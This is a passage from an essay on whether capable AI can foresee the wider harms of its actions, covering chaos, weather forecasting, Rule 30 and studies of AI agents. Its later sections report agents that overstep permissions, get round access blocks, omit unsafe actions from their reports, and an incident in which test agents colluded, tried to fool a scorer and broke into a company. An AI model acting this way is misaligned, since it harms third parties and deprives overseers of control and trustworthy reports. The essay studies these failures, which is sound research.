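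Within an hour, many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic. This relieved the networks but did nothing to limit the worm's spread, because it had already infected almost every computer it could. Slammer was easy to block because it used a channel that carried little else of importance. Moore and colleagues warn that if it had used the same channel as web pages, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm did.

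Another reason an accidental worm is likely to be milder than a deliberate one is that its author doesn't want to destroy anything, so most of the damage comes from congestion, which ends when people remove the copies. Slammer existed only in a computer's memory, so shutting down the server removed it. People can also restore lost data from a copy the worm couldn't reach. Hosts killed by a disease can't be restored, so the history of worms may make accidents with living things that copy themselves look safer than they are.

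Slammer's damage depended partly on its author's choices, since a worm that erased disks would have done far more. But as with Austin's rabbits, the other limits came from what the worm spread through rather than what its author knew. The number of victims depended on how many people had neglected to install a six-month-old patch, and the consequences depended on what those people used their computers for. Davis-Besse lost a display and kept its protection functions because of how the plant was arranged.

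## Would a complete causal model be enough to predict the wider effects?

Robert Morris understood how his worm spread but misjudged what it would do, because one of his numbers was much too low. A defender of premise 2 can answer that his model was incomplete, and that an AI that knew every mechanism could predict the wider effects of its actions. We can test this answer on systems simple enough for anyone to know the whole mechanism.

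### Thirty steps ahead

The logistic map replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), then repeats this with each result. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then 0.9943, then 0.0225. The process involves no chance, and anyone who knows the rule has a complete causal model of the system.

If an agent measures the starting value with a small error, each step multiplies the error by about 4|1 − 2x|, which is nearly 4 when x is close to 0 or 1 and less than 1 when x is close to one half. The error doubles on average because x can be written as sin²(πθ). Since 4 sin²(πθ) cos²(πθ) = sin²(2πθ), each step doubles θ, along with any error in θ.

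An error of one in ten billion therefore grows to about 2ⁿ × 10⁻¹⁰ after n steps. It reaches 0.1 after about 30 steps, when 2ⁿ is about a billion, and the forecast is worthless soon afterwards.

| Error in the starting value | Steps until the error reaches 0.1 |
|---|---|
| One in ten thousand | About 10 |
| One in ten million | About 20 |
| One in ten billion | About 30 |
| One in ten trillion | About 40 |

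Measuring a thousand times more precisely lets an agent predict only ten more steps, and to predict 60 steps ahead instead of 30, it would have to measure a billion times more precisely. A system that magnifies small errors like this is *chaotic*. More causal knowledge doesn't help, because the agent's error is in its measurement of the system's present state, not in its understanding of how the system works.

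### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz made this problem famous. *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (Lorenz, 1963) showed that in simple equations for a moving fluid, slightly different starting states can develop into considerably different ones.

In the logistic map, an agent can predict as far ahead as it likes if it measures accurately enough. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains why this may not be possible for the weather. Errors about a small eddy grow faster than errors about a cloud, which grow faster than errors about a storm. Suppose a computer model divides the atmosphere into boxes and can predict storms seven days ahead. If the boxes are made half as wide, the remaining errors are in smaller features, where they grow twice as fast, so the forecast gains only 3.5 days. The next halving gains 1.75 days,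 and the total never passes 14 days however small the boxes become. Lorenz based this argument on a simplified model that he published in 1969, so it isn't a proof about the full equations of fluid flow.

*Climatic Predictability* (Lorenz, 1975) put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at a few weeks, and estimates have changed little since then. According to *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025), cutting errors in the starting data to a tenth of today's level would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Simulations with almost perfect starting data reach 17 days there and more than 20 in the tropics. The average of many forecasts can keep some skill for about 23 days.

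Vonich and Hakim think the true limit may be longer. They took 2020 forecasts from GraphCast, an AI weather model, and adjusted the starting conditions until the forecasts matched the weather that followed. This reduced the error at ten days by 86 percent, and the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days. But they could find these starting conditions only because they already knew what weather had followed. The same conditions improved the forecasts of a second AI model, Pangu-Weather, much less, which suggests that some of the adjustments made up for faults in GraphCast.

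Another reason for caution about these results comes from *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, in which Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that errors grow too slowly in AI weather models because the models learn from records that leave out small, fast motions. They tested versions of Pangu-Weather that move forward in time steps of different lengths. The version with one-day steps made skilful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the version with one-hour steps, tiny errors grew much faster, more as they do in physics-based models, and forecasts were skilful for only 2.0 days.

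Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks on a toy atmosphere with slow and fast variables. Networks trained on all the data behaved more like the toy atmosphere, but they forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than networks trained only on those variables, sampled at widely spaced times. Premise 2 depends on a richer model predicting more, which did not happen here. The accurate AI models also have trouble with extreme weather unlike anything in their records, so their accuracy on ordinary days is poor evidence that they would predict an unprecedented event.

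The limit on prediction is weeks by any of these estimates, but some harms take decades to appear, such as the damage CFCs did to the ozone layer.

### A world with no measurement error

Chaos is a problem only for an agent that doesn't know the starting state exactly. The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed another obstacle, *computational irreducibility*, that would remain even if the agent knew that state exactly. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome faster than by running or simulating it step by step.

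His favourite example is Rule 30, a *cellular automaton*, which is a row of cells that all change together according to a fixed rule. To find the colour of a cell in the next row, look at the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. The new cell is black if exactly one of these statements is true: the cell above and to the left is black; at least one of the other two is black. Starting from a single black cell, and writing 1 for black and 0 for white, the rule gives these rows:

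```
        1
       111
      11001
     1101111
    110010001
```

The column down the middle begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Wolfram (2019) reports in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that it doesn't settle into a repeating pattern in its first billion steps. The agent has a complete causal model and an exact starting state, and never has to round a number. But the only known way to find the millionth cell of the column is essentially to fill in the rows above it, which takes about a trillion cell updates.

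The logistic map shows that chaos and irreducibility are different. It is chaotic, but it has a shortcut, since x after n steps is sin²(2ⁿπθ). An agent that knew θ exactly could jump to the millionth step without calculating the others. No one knows of a similar formula for Rule 30, even for an agent that knows its starting state exactly.

Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut. Wolfram offered $10,000 for settling whether finding the nth cell always takes at least about n steps. The question was still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a website about the problem. Even if finding the cell does always take at least about n steps, there could still be a large shortcut, because running the rule takes about n² updates. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata*, a September 2026 paper, notes that any improvement on n² would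 be of interest.

Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, formally defined irreducibility and proved that no method can find the nth state of an irreducible process faster than simulating it. But *Explaining Emergence* (2023) notes that nobody had rigorously shown that Rule 110, another cellular automaton, meets the definition. Rule 110 can carry out any computation a computer can, as *Cellular Automata* explains. No single method can therefore answer every question about what Rule 110 will eventually do, though particular questions may still have quick answers.

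Wolfram also argues, but has not proved, that irreducible processes are abundant in nature. If he is right, an agent could know every mechanism in an economy or an ecosystem and still have to simulate it to find out what an action would do. A fast enough computer could run the simulation ahead of the real process, but this would take a lot of computation. If the work grows with the square of the number of steps, as it does when we run Rule 30, a hundred times more computing power lets the agent predict only ten times further ahead. An agent simulating a real ecosystem would also have to measure its starting state, and chaos would limit its predictions by amplifying any measurement errors.

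### Superintelligence and pinball

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that a mind bound by the laws of physics would be unable to make many predictions we care about, even with unlimited intelligence and computing power. Its measurements can't be perfect, and chaos can magnify even uncertainty about single atoms until it affects large objects.

Heninger (2023) calculated that in pinball, for example, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a round bumper. Twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or about 244 million, so an initial uncertainty the width of an atom grows to a couple of centimetres, about the size of a bumper. After that, no player, however intelligent, can predict where the ball will go.

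AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) considers a kind of story in which an AI locked in a box says something that makes its listener speak to the next person in a slightly different tone, starting a long chain of events that ends with factories able to kill everyone. It argues that no intelligence could plan this, because chaos would make some link in the chain unpredictable. It also argues that human brains are partly chaotic, which would make people harder to manipulate.

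The replies mostly defend the power of a superintelligence. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that if chaos prevented effective planning, it would prevent human planning too, yet humans plan quite well. To show that an AI couldn't do much better, it argues, someone would have to establish that we have already found nearly all the regularity in the world. The post adds that an agent can sometimes control what it can't predict. For example, a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another) swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright.

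Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* make similar points. People prepare for a range of weather when they can't forecast it, and an expert pinball player keeps the ball away from the parts of the table where its path becomes chaotic. An AI could likewise choose plans that don't depend on things it can't predict. One commenter says the post conflates two claims, that an AI would be far from omniscient and that it would have little room to surpass us, when the first may be true without the second.

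These replies seem right about power. AI Impacts itself doubts that chaos would let humans with narrow AI tools compete with a superintelligence. But the replies count against premise 2, because an agent that can get what it wants by controlling a system or avoiding its unpredictable parts can be powerful without being able to predict very much. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees through a winter nobody could have forecast, even if the heating has chaotic side effects.

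### Risks without details

However, Premise 2 doesn't require an agent to foresee the details. An agent can often predict an average or a risk much further ahead than it can predict particular events.

Suppose a disaster happens whenever x in the logistic map rises above 0.99. After 30 or 40 steps, an agent can't say whether the next step will bring one. But for almost any starting value, the long-run share of steps with x above a is 1 − (2/π) arcsin(√a). For a = 0.99 this is about 6.4 percent, so the agent can confidently expect a disaster about once every 16 steps on average.

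The agent can also predict what would happen if someone changed the rule. If it replaces the 4 with 3.2, the disasters stop, because x(1 − x) is never more than one quarter and so x can't exceed 0.8 after the first step. If the agent then changes the 3.2 back to 4, it brings the disasters back, and it can know that it will do so without being able to predict when the first one will come.

Climate scientists do much the same. Lorenz distinguished between predicting how the climate will change over time and predicting how it would respond to a change in conditions, such as a doubling of carbon dioxide. The second kind of prediction doesn't depend on the order in which the weather happens. NASA made this kind of prediction when it simulated the ozone layer in a world that never gave up CFCs, and it didn't need to know the weather on any day in 2065 to do so.

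So an agent may know that an act is dangerous without knowing what will follow from it. For harms that an act usually causes, this is a good defence of premise 2 against the objection from chaos. It may also help with irreducible processes, which can have some regular features. The middle column of Rule 30 is unpredictable in practice, but white triangles appear along the right edge of the pattern. The width of each triangle depends only on how many times the row number can be divided by 2, so anyone can quickly work out the triangle at row one trillion.

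But averages aren't always predictable either. The middle column of Rule 30 looks like a series of fair coin tosses, yet nobody has proved that black and white cells are equally common in the long run. An agent could estimate the share of black cells by observing many of them, but it couldn't estimate the average effects of a catastrophe this way because it can't observe enough catastrophes.

Heninger and Johnson also mention chaotic systems whose statistics change unpredictably, and others that can settle into different patterns depending on how they start. Lorenz had raised the second possibility for the climate. Some of the simplest climate models have two stable states, one like an ice age and one like the present, and which one lasts may be a matter of chance. He warned that a formula fitted to one state may fail in the other, and all our standard weather measurements come from a warm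 period. An agent about to do something nobody has done before has the same problem, because its statistics come from the world before the act.

Rare disasters are hard to predict even when the underlying statistics don't change. Weather forecasters typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions and count how many contain a storm. If an act has a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, 50 runs will show no catastrophe about 95 percent of the time. An AI could run many thousands, but that would help only if its model was right about the unlikely ways a catastrophe can happen. The theorems about capable agents don't show that they must learn about such rare events. To predict a cascading failure on a power grid, the AI would also need to know how heavily the lines were loaded that day.

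### Holding back

An agent that knows how little it can foresee might decline to act. This reply gives up part of premise 2 but keeps the conclusion of the foresight argument, because an agent that acts only when it can foresee the outcome won't cause an unforeseen catastrophe.

To do this, the agent has to know where its predictions fail. In the logistic map, it can work this out because it can calculate from the rule how fast errors grow. But it also needs to know how accurate its measurements are, which depends on its instruments. And it has to know that its model is complete, which it can't establish from the model alone.

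An agent could overestimate its own foresight by relying on an AI weather model that forecasts well. Suppose it used the model to estimate how much further ahead it could forecast if it measured the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately. According to Vonich and Hakim, tiny errors in GraphCast double about once a day. Errors a thousand times smaller would take about ten doublings to grow back to their original size, so the agent would expect about ten more days. On the usual view of the atmosphere, it would gain much less, because errors about small eddies would soon spoil the forecast anyway. The model's excellent record on ordinary forecasts would give the agent no reason to doubt the estimate.

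An agent that tries to avoid such mistakes by assuming its model always has gaps will be uncertain about the effects of everything it might do, including doing nothing. If a butterfly's wings can set off a tornado, they can equally well prevent one, so being unable to foresee an act's results is not in itself a reason to avoid it. Caution makes sense when the unforeseen results are more likely to be bad than good, or when the bad ones would be much larger than the good ones or impossible to undo. To tell which acts call for caution, the agent needs to know something about the effects it can't predict in detail.

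An agent that can predict the wider effects of its actions also needs a reason to care about them. Suppose two agents have the same perfect model of a power grid, and both predict that loosening a threshold has a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophic blackout next year. The change is worth 1 point to each of them this quarter. The first agent counts the blackout as a loss of a million points, so it expects to lose 1,000 points on average and leaves the threshold alone. The second is scored only on this quarter's outages, so it expects to lose nothing and makes the change. They agree about every mechanism and probability, so only their goals can explain why they act differently.

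Relief agencies deal with both requirements openly. Palmer describes how they used to wait for a disaster before sending food and medicine, because single forecasts were too unreliable. Now they weigh costs against benefits to choose a threshold in advance, and send supplies whenever the forecast probability of extreme weather passes it. Forecasters can tell them the probability and warn them when the forecasts disagree too much to rely on any one of them. But an agency can't work out where to set the threshold from forecasts alone, and it would have no reason to set one if it didn't care whether people went hungry.

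## Do today's AI systems combine dangerous skill with poor foresight?

Relief agencies use their forecasts because preventing hunger is their job. According to premise 3, any agent able to predict a harm will make the prediction and use it before acting. Researchers can now start to test this on AI agents, which are models that operate computers with little supervision and sometimes cause trouble during ordinary work.

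### Ignorance, neglect and disregard

Suppose an office manager asks an AI agent to free up space on a server, and it deletes a folder that her colleagues are still using. The deletion has three possible explanations.

- Ignorance: the agent couldn't have predicted that the colleagues would lose their work, even if someone had asked it.
- Neglect: it could have predicted the loss if someone had asked, but it didn't do so during the task.
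- Disregard: it predicted the loss and deleted the folder anyway.

Midgley was ignorant of what CFCs would do to the ozone layer. The gardener neglected what she knew about dogs, and she disregarded the danger to the hedgehog. Only neglect contradicts premise 3. Ignorance counts against premise 2 if the agent has a rich causal model. Disregard is compatible with all three premises, but it doesn't help the colleagues.

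The folder is gone in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, a tester can ask the same model in a separate conversation what deleting the folder would do, and can rerun the task with a neutral mention that colleagues use the folder.

| Explanation | Answer to the question | Behaviour after the mention |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Doesn't predict the loss | Spares the folder |
| Neglect | Predicts the loss | Spares the folder |
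| Disregard | Predicts the loss | Deletes the folder |

Real agents vary from run to run, so the tester has to compare rates. Suppose the agent deletes the folder in 40 of 100 runs without the mention and in 10 of 100 runs with it. When asked, it predicts the loss 90 times out of 100. The mention prevented 30 deletions. Ignorance can explain at most 10 of those, because the agent failed to predict the loss only 10 times, so neglect explains at least 20. The 10 deletions that still happen after the mention look like disregard.

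This calculation assumes that the mention only brings a fact to the agent's attention. The agent might instead take it as a hint that the manager wants the folder kept, and then disregard would look like neglect. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which helps to tell the two apart. If an agent writes that colleagues will lose their work and then deletes the folder, disregard is the likely explanation. If it writes nothing about them, we learn less, because a model may not write down everything that affects its choice.

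### Good directions from a bad map

These failures are easy to confuse. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained language models on millions of turn-by-turn routes through Manhattan without showing them a map. One model, trained on the shortest routes between pairs of intersections, found the true shortest route between new pairs 97 percent of the time.

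A driver who knew the streets that well could cope with a detour, but the model often could not. When the team replaced 1 percent of its turns with other legal turns chosen at random, the share of valid routes fell from 99 percent to 69 percent. With 10 percent replaced, it fell to 8 percent.

A second model, trained on random routes through the city, handled detours much better, and still produced valid routes 97 percent of the time when Vafa and colleagues replaced half its turns. But when they used its directions to reconstruct the map it seemed to be following, the map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They concluded that this model was also very far from having learned the real map.

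That conclusion was probably wrong about the second model. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activity inside it and found an accurate map. For 99.6 percent of intersections, they could use this activity to detect the taxi's presence at least nine times out of ten. They also altered the activity so that it represented the taxi at another intersection, and the model usually chose the correct turn for that position.

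The model made most of its illegal turns because it lost track of where it was. This tended to happen late in a long ride with the destination still far away, a situation it had almost never encountered in training. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the internal signal for the correct intersection, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent.

They ran the same check on the model trained on shortest routes, and it could identify only 12.7 percent of intersections that reliably. So this model mostly lacked the map, while the other model had it but sometimes failed to use it properly. In those failures, the other model used its map as if it were at a different corner, which isn't quite neglect. It was also much larger and learned from about 30 times as many routes, so the wandering may not be the only reason it learned the streets better.

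The theorems about capable agents don't establish whether an agent uses the world model its behaviour encodes. The taxi models show that we can't tell even from poor performance whether the knowledge is missing. A tester who sees an AI agent do something harmful therefore shouldn't assume that it didn't know the action would cause harm.

### Ordinary requests with unwanted results

Today's agents are trained on far more than taxi directions, and almost any of them could explain why people shouldn't delete other people's files. In three 2026 studies, researchers gave such agents ordinary requests, and nobody tried to trick or misuse them.

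Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, searched for innocent-sounding requests that lead agents to do harm. They started with everyday computer tasks and had an AI model reword them slightly. If the agent did no harm, the AI model reviewed the attempt and tried another wording, up to ten times. In one example, a user asks for a new account with restricted access, and the agent changes the whole machine's security settings in a way that makes it easier to break into.

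For Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the search succeeded from 72.5 percent of its starting points on operating-system tasks and 60.8 percent on tasks involving several applications. For the larger Claude 4.5 Opus, which the team tested on only 60 starting points of each kind, the rates were 85.0 and 86.7 percent. The team was looking for wordings that cause harm, so these rates don't estimate how often agents do harm in everyday use. An AI model judged whether each run was harmful, and human reviewers confirmed 79.5 percent of the verdicts of harm they checked.

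*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond to errors during ordinary tasks like reading a file or fetching a web page. The researchers simulated one of seven common errors, such as a missing file or a refusal of permission. The agent could have reported the problem, but in 1,297 of 2,000 runs (64.9 percent) it did something they rated as unsafe at medium or high severity, such as searching through unrelated files, getting round an access restriction or emailing a stranger. When no error occurred, the same method found one such action in 406 successful runs.

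Nearly half of these runs used OpenAI's GPT-5. The team ran seven other models from OpenAI, Google and xAI fewer times each, and tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a small pilot. An AI model classified the behaviour and agreed with human experts on 96.5 percent of the actions the experts checked. A second AI model agreed with the first only 82 percent of the time on whether a run contained anything unsafe, so the 64.9 percent figure is approximate.

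In a trial run before the main study, an agent running on GPT-5.2 tried to fetch a text file that didn't exist from a researcher's website. It looked for the file among the researcher's public code projects and read every text file there. One of them was a well-known AI safety test that included requests for bioweapon instructions. The agent's OpenAI account was blocked, and the matter eventually reached the university's administration and campus security. No one could reasonably expect the agent to predict all that, but it might have realised that reading someone's files indiscriminately could turn up something sensitive.

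*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a stricter definition of going too far. Each of its 201 office tasks, which involve email, calendars and support tickets, comes with a list of the changes the user has authorised, and a program compares this list with what the agent did. Eleven models each tried every task once and made unauthorised changes in 15.2 percent of runs. Among the runs that achieved what the user wanted, which an ordinary test would have counted as successes, the figure was 12.8 percent.

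The models made unauthorised changes most often when requests were ambiguous. For example, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two emails with that subject. The models had instructions to ask when a request was ambiguous, yet they made a change without asking in 38.8 percent of these runs, compared with 8.4 percent on the other tasks. An unauthorised change isn't necessarily harmful, and if we count only those visible to people outside the organisation, the overall rate falls from 15.2 to 7.6 percent.

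### What the agents may have known

None of these three studies asked a model, in a separate conversation, to predict the effects of an action it had taken, so they offer only indirect clues about whether the agents were ignorant of those effects.

Jones and colleagues tried to exclude plain mistakes, such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save". Where an agent wrote out its reasoning, they counted a harm only if the reasoning showed a deliberate effort towards the harmful result. Such an effort doesn't prove disregard, because an agent can act deliberately without foreseeing the harm. In the example of the restricted account, the agent changed the settings for the whole machine because it misread the request as requiring this. It may never have considered how the change would affect the machine's security.

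The team also found patterns in the wordings that worked. For example, a vague request to clean up often led an agent to delete too much. The agents didn't reliably take basic precautions that nobody had spelled out, such as preserving data or keeping changes small. This looks like neglect, because a model that knows a lot about computers almost certainly knows why people take these precautions.

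Jha and colleagues varied how much effort GPT-5 put into its reasoning and found no fall in unsafe behaviour at the higher settings, although more thinking might be expected to help if neglect is the explanation. Perhaps the agents were disregarding harms they already knew about. Or perhaps they spent the extra thought on how to get the file rather than on who might object, and so still neglected the harms.

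*Task Success Is Not Enough* also tests two possible remedies on 115 tasks. Requiring agents to confirm changes first cut unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 percent in three models, but their task completion rates fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Confirmation can work whatever the cause, so we can't infer from this which failure was responsible. A structured preview of each change should be more informative, since it draws the agent's attention to what it is about to do. It clearly improved only one model, Qwen 3.5 Plus. This is some evidence against simple neglect in the others, although an agent can preview a change correctly without thinking about its consequences.

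Agents left about half of their unsafe actions out of their final reports to the user, perhaps to hide them or perhaps because they didn't consider them worth mentioning. In one run of the pilot with Claude Opus 4.8, the agent worked out that a network block was stopping it from reaching a website, so it stopped and recorded this. A setting that keeps the agent working until it reaches its goal then prompted it to continue, and it got round the block. It knew about the block, but we don't know whether it expected any harm to follow.

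Jha and colleagues found tentative signs that some unsafe behaviour becomes more common as models improve, though it should become less common if ignorance is the main cause. Five of the 13 types they studied became steadily more common from GPT-4o through GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and also from the smallest version of GPT-5.4 to the largest. These were the types that take the most skill, such as getting round restrictions on remote access. The team had far fewer runs for each of the other models than for GPT-5, and it counted unsafe actions rather than measuring damage.

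The office tasks suggest a different pattern. GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5 percent of its runs, compared with 17.4 percent for its smaller version, GPT-5.4-mini. This is compatible with the earlier result if better models understand requests better but also find more ways past an obstacle. More ability would probably help an agent avoid forwarding the wrong email, but it may also make it easier for the agent to break a rule when it can't finish the job otherwise.

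### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The best evidence of the agents' reasoning is in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's investigators worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and had access to about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

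OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to obtain a secret code by exploiting one specific flaw in a program. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible because the flaw can't be used to get the code. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of those involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

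The agents wanted a passing score. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the secret codes without exploiting the flaws. But they believed that an automatic scorer would read the records of their work and reject any code obtained that way, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents, though many agents did help each other to their own detriment.

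The attack was unnecessary even for this purpose, because OpenAI hadn't set up the check that the agents were trying to fool. They could have submitted the codes on the first day and received full marks. They had read about the check in the paper that describes the test, and their hacking skill didn't correct their mistaken belief that it was in use. They knew enough to break into a company but didn't know that doing so wouldn't improve their score, which they cared about more than anything else.

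The agents knew they had gone beyond their task. METR checked between 10 and 30 records and found that agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside their assignment. One noted that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another recognised that the attack was out of bounds, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents did hold back. One judged that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another realised it could restart or delete machines Hugging Face was using, and decided not to because of the ethical risk, though it continued with the rest of the attack. A third asked the others whether it should email a researcher to request access to some data, and dropped the idea when one objected. So at least some agents could recognise possible harm to other people and change their plans because of it.

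However, an agent can recognise that an act is forbidden without predicting its effects. In the reasoning that METR quotes, agents ask whether the attack is within the task or ethical, but hardly ever work out how it would affect the company or its customers. They are much more thorough about their own scores. One agent, considering a risky experiment on the scorer, put the chance of spoiling its own result at more than 10 percent and the chance of any benefit at less than 5 percent, and dropped the plan. This fits the theorems, under which a capable agent needs to know only about the side effects that touch its goal. The quotations are a small selection, though, and OpenAI limited how many METR could publish, so other agents may have thought more about the victims.

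An earlier incident may have been an accident. On 4 July, agents used one of OpenAI's internal services so heavily that it broke down. OpenAI investigated and two days later switched to a fresh copy of the service, which erased the messages agents had left each other there. METR doesn't report whether any agent had expected this. The agents lost their means of cooperating as a result, so the breakdown looks more like the congestion that Robert Morris's worm caused than a harm they foresaw and accepted.

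METR searched all the records for agents that considered alerting a human. It found between three and six, and none of them alerted anyone. One reasoned that it wasn't its task to report exposed passwords. Others saw no easy way to report and didn't look for one.

There are two reasons to be careful with these findings. The records were so long that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, for much of the analysis, which tended to favor the agents. And because OpenAI had deactivated the main model, METR couldn't ask it what it would have expected the attack to do.

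### Mostly neglect and disregard

Ignorance seems to explain the least of this behaviour. It accounts for most of the failures of the taxi model trained on shortest routes, and perhaps for the trouble with campus security. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also didn't know how OpenAI would score them. But they knew they had no permission to attack the company, and people have described most of the harms in the other studies many times in text these models were trained on.

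The break-in is the best evidence of disregard. Many agents recognised they were doing something wrong but carried on because it might help their score. They may also have neglected the consequences, since an agent can know it is trespassing without thinking about who will suffer. Neglect could plausibly explain much of the behaviour in the three studies, especially when an agent guesses which email to forward or deletes too much after a vague request to clean up. To confirm this, someone would have to ask the same models what those actions would lead to.

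Premise 3 therefore looks doubtful for present AI systems, but this evidence doesn't refute it. The results count more strongly against the assumption that an agent which foresees a disaster will avoid it, because hundreds of agents went ahead with an attack that many of them had recognised as wrong. The foresight argument needs that assumption to show that a capable AI is safe.

### From a break-in to a catastrophe

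One of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence. The incident is a better warning about AI systems that disregard harm than about accidents, because these agents attacked the company on purpose.

Even as a warning about disregard, this case may not apply directly to civilisation-scale damage. The agent that was willing to trespass wouldn't delete machines, which suggests that some agents become more cautious as the harm gets worse. An agent might break into a company for a better score but refuse to risk millions of lives. METR's investigation didn't cover whether these agents would have done anything more harmful.

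There is less reason for hope when an agent neglects to predict the effects of its actions, because it then doesn't find out how serious the harm would be. The AI agent that loosens safety thresholds on a power grid would make the same small change whether the result was a flickering light or a continental blackout. Its caution about large disasters would help only if something prompted it to consider that it might cause one.

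The three studies may also understate how often an AI agent would fail to foresee a catastrophe. The harms they cover are familiar and mostly immediate, such as lost data or an email to the wrong person. A civilisation-scale accident would probably involve an unfamiliar chain of events over months or years. An agent that can easily predict the effect of deleting a file might have no idea how a chain of thirty events would affect a food supply.

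The number of agents matters too, as it does with careless acts. If one agent can start a disaster alone, and each of 700 agents independently has a 99.9 percent chance of holding back, the chance that they all hold back is only about 50 percent. But copies of the same model may not act independently, and may all hold back or all join in. Of the 533 agents that were already exchanging messages when the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90 percent took part.

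## Will the danger come from general models or from specialised tools?

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on models trained on a huge range of text, so they could have worked out whom the attack would hurt. AlphaFold cannot work out whom its results might hurt, because it only takes in a protein's sequence and returns a shape. If the most dangerous systems resemble those agents, the main questions are whether they use what they know to foresee harm before acting, and whether they care about it. If they resemble AlphaFold, the people who run them have to foresee the harm.

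General models and specialised tools call for different precautions. Testers can ask a general model what an action would lead to, and its developers can try to train it to check before acting. Neither is possible with a program whose only output is a shape, so its safety depends on who uses it and what they know.

### Narrow jobs and narrow knowledge

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thought that studies of superintelligence focused too much on a single mind-like agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services that perform tasks. Agents would be just one kind of service. Together, these services could eventually match a superintelligent mind, even at developing new services.

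Drexler gives translation as an example of a service that could be both superintelligent and safe. Broad knowledge of the world improves a translation, but the service still only translates, so a system can have a narrow job without having narrow knowledge. Import AI (2026), a newsletter about AI research, credits Drexler with seeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter powerful AI as a set of services. He was right that the services would have narrow jobs, but many of them now run on a few general models. AlphaFold, by contrast, is narrow in both its job and its knowledge.

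The AI agent that maintains a power grid's software could be built from a general language model or trained only on grid software and outage counts. An operator couldn't tell which kind of agent it was from a fall in the outage count.

Drexler expected services to be guided by models of what people approve and disapprove of. Such a model could predict that people would hate a continental blackout, but not that loosening a threshold would cause one. Some other part of the system has to describe the consequences first. If the grid agent reports only that outages will fall by 8 percent, the approval model has no basis for predicting disapproval.

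He also acknowledges that AI services could empower people who want to do harm and could make dangerous agents easier to build. He adds that more study is needed on how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging among services.

### Foresight without an agent

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build a system that predicts harm but has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls it Scientist AI. One part proposes causal theories to explain the data, and gives more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data well. The other answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, and outputs only a probability.

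Suppose two theories explain the data about a new chemical equally well. According to one, the chemical has a 20 percent chance of poisoning fish, and according to the other it has no chance. Bengio and colleagues point out that ordinary training may lead an AI to rely on just one theory, which could be the one that predicts no risk. Scientist AI would average the two predictions and answer 10 percent.

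One proposed use of Scientist AI is as a guardrail for AI agents. When an agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability of harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. The guardrail therefore does what the agent would do if premise 3 were true, whether or not the agent would actually do it.

The guardrail still depends on premise 2. Averaging helps only if some of the theories include the harm, and a Scientist AI with the data of 1928 would probably have had few theories in which chlorine damages ozone. A threshold for single actions can also let small risks add up. If the guardrail blocks only actions with more than a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, an agent can keep taking actions that each have a one in a thousand chance. After 693 of them, a disaster is more likely than not. The threshold therefore has to depend on both how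 often agents will act and how bad the harm would be.

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI poses the dangers they describe only if it has intelligence, goals and the ability to act on the world. Removing any one would prevent most of the ways people might lose control of it. Scientist AI has no goals and can do little except state probabilities. Bengio and colleagues also discuss limiting an agent's intelligence by training it for a single task. They think some of these narrow agents might be safe to run, though such agents could still collude.

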